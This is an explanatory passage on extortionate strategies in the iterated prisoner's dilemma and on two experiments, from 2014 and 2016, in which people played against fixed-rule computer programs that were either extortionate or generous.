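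Refusing lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortionist's by 2.73. If the extortionist could get 3 a round by cooperating fairly with everyone, extortion yields more only if more than about 73% of opponents submit. Press and Dyson noted that an opponent who understands the rule, and thinks the extortionist might change it, faces something like an ultimatum. Such an opponent can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms.

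Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested such strategies on people in 2014. Each participant played 60 rounds against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. The generous programs let the participant score higher than the program when cooperation was incomplete. The extortionate programs scored higher than every person they played, but earned less than the generous programs did. Participants refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, although this lowered their own earnings too.

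A second experiment, published by Zhijian Wang and colleagues in 2016, used longer games and got a different result. When participants had enough time to learn and knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits the idea that people resist partly to make an opponent change its behaviour, which is pointless against a program that can't. The extra rounds also gave participants more time to discover that giving in earned them more.

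The programs in both experiments followed fixed rules and couldn't choose their opponents or leave alone people who resisted. The experiments therefore show when people resist extortion, but they don't test whether a reputation for resisting would have kept an extortionist away.
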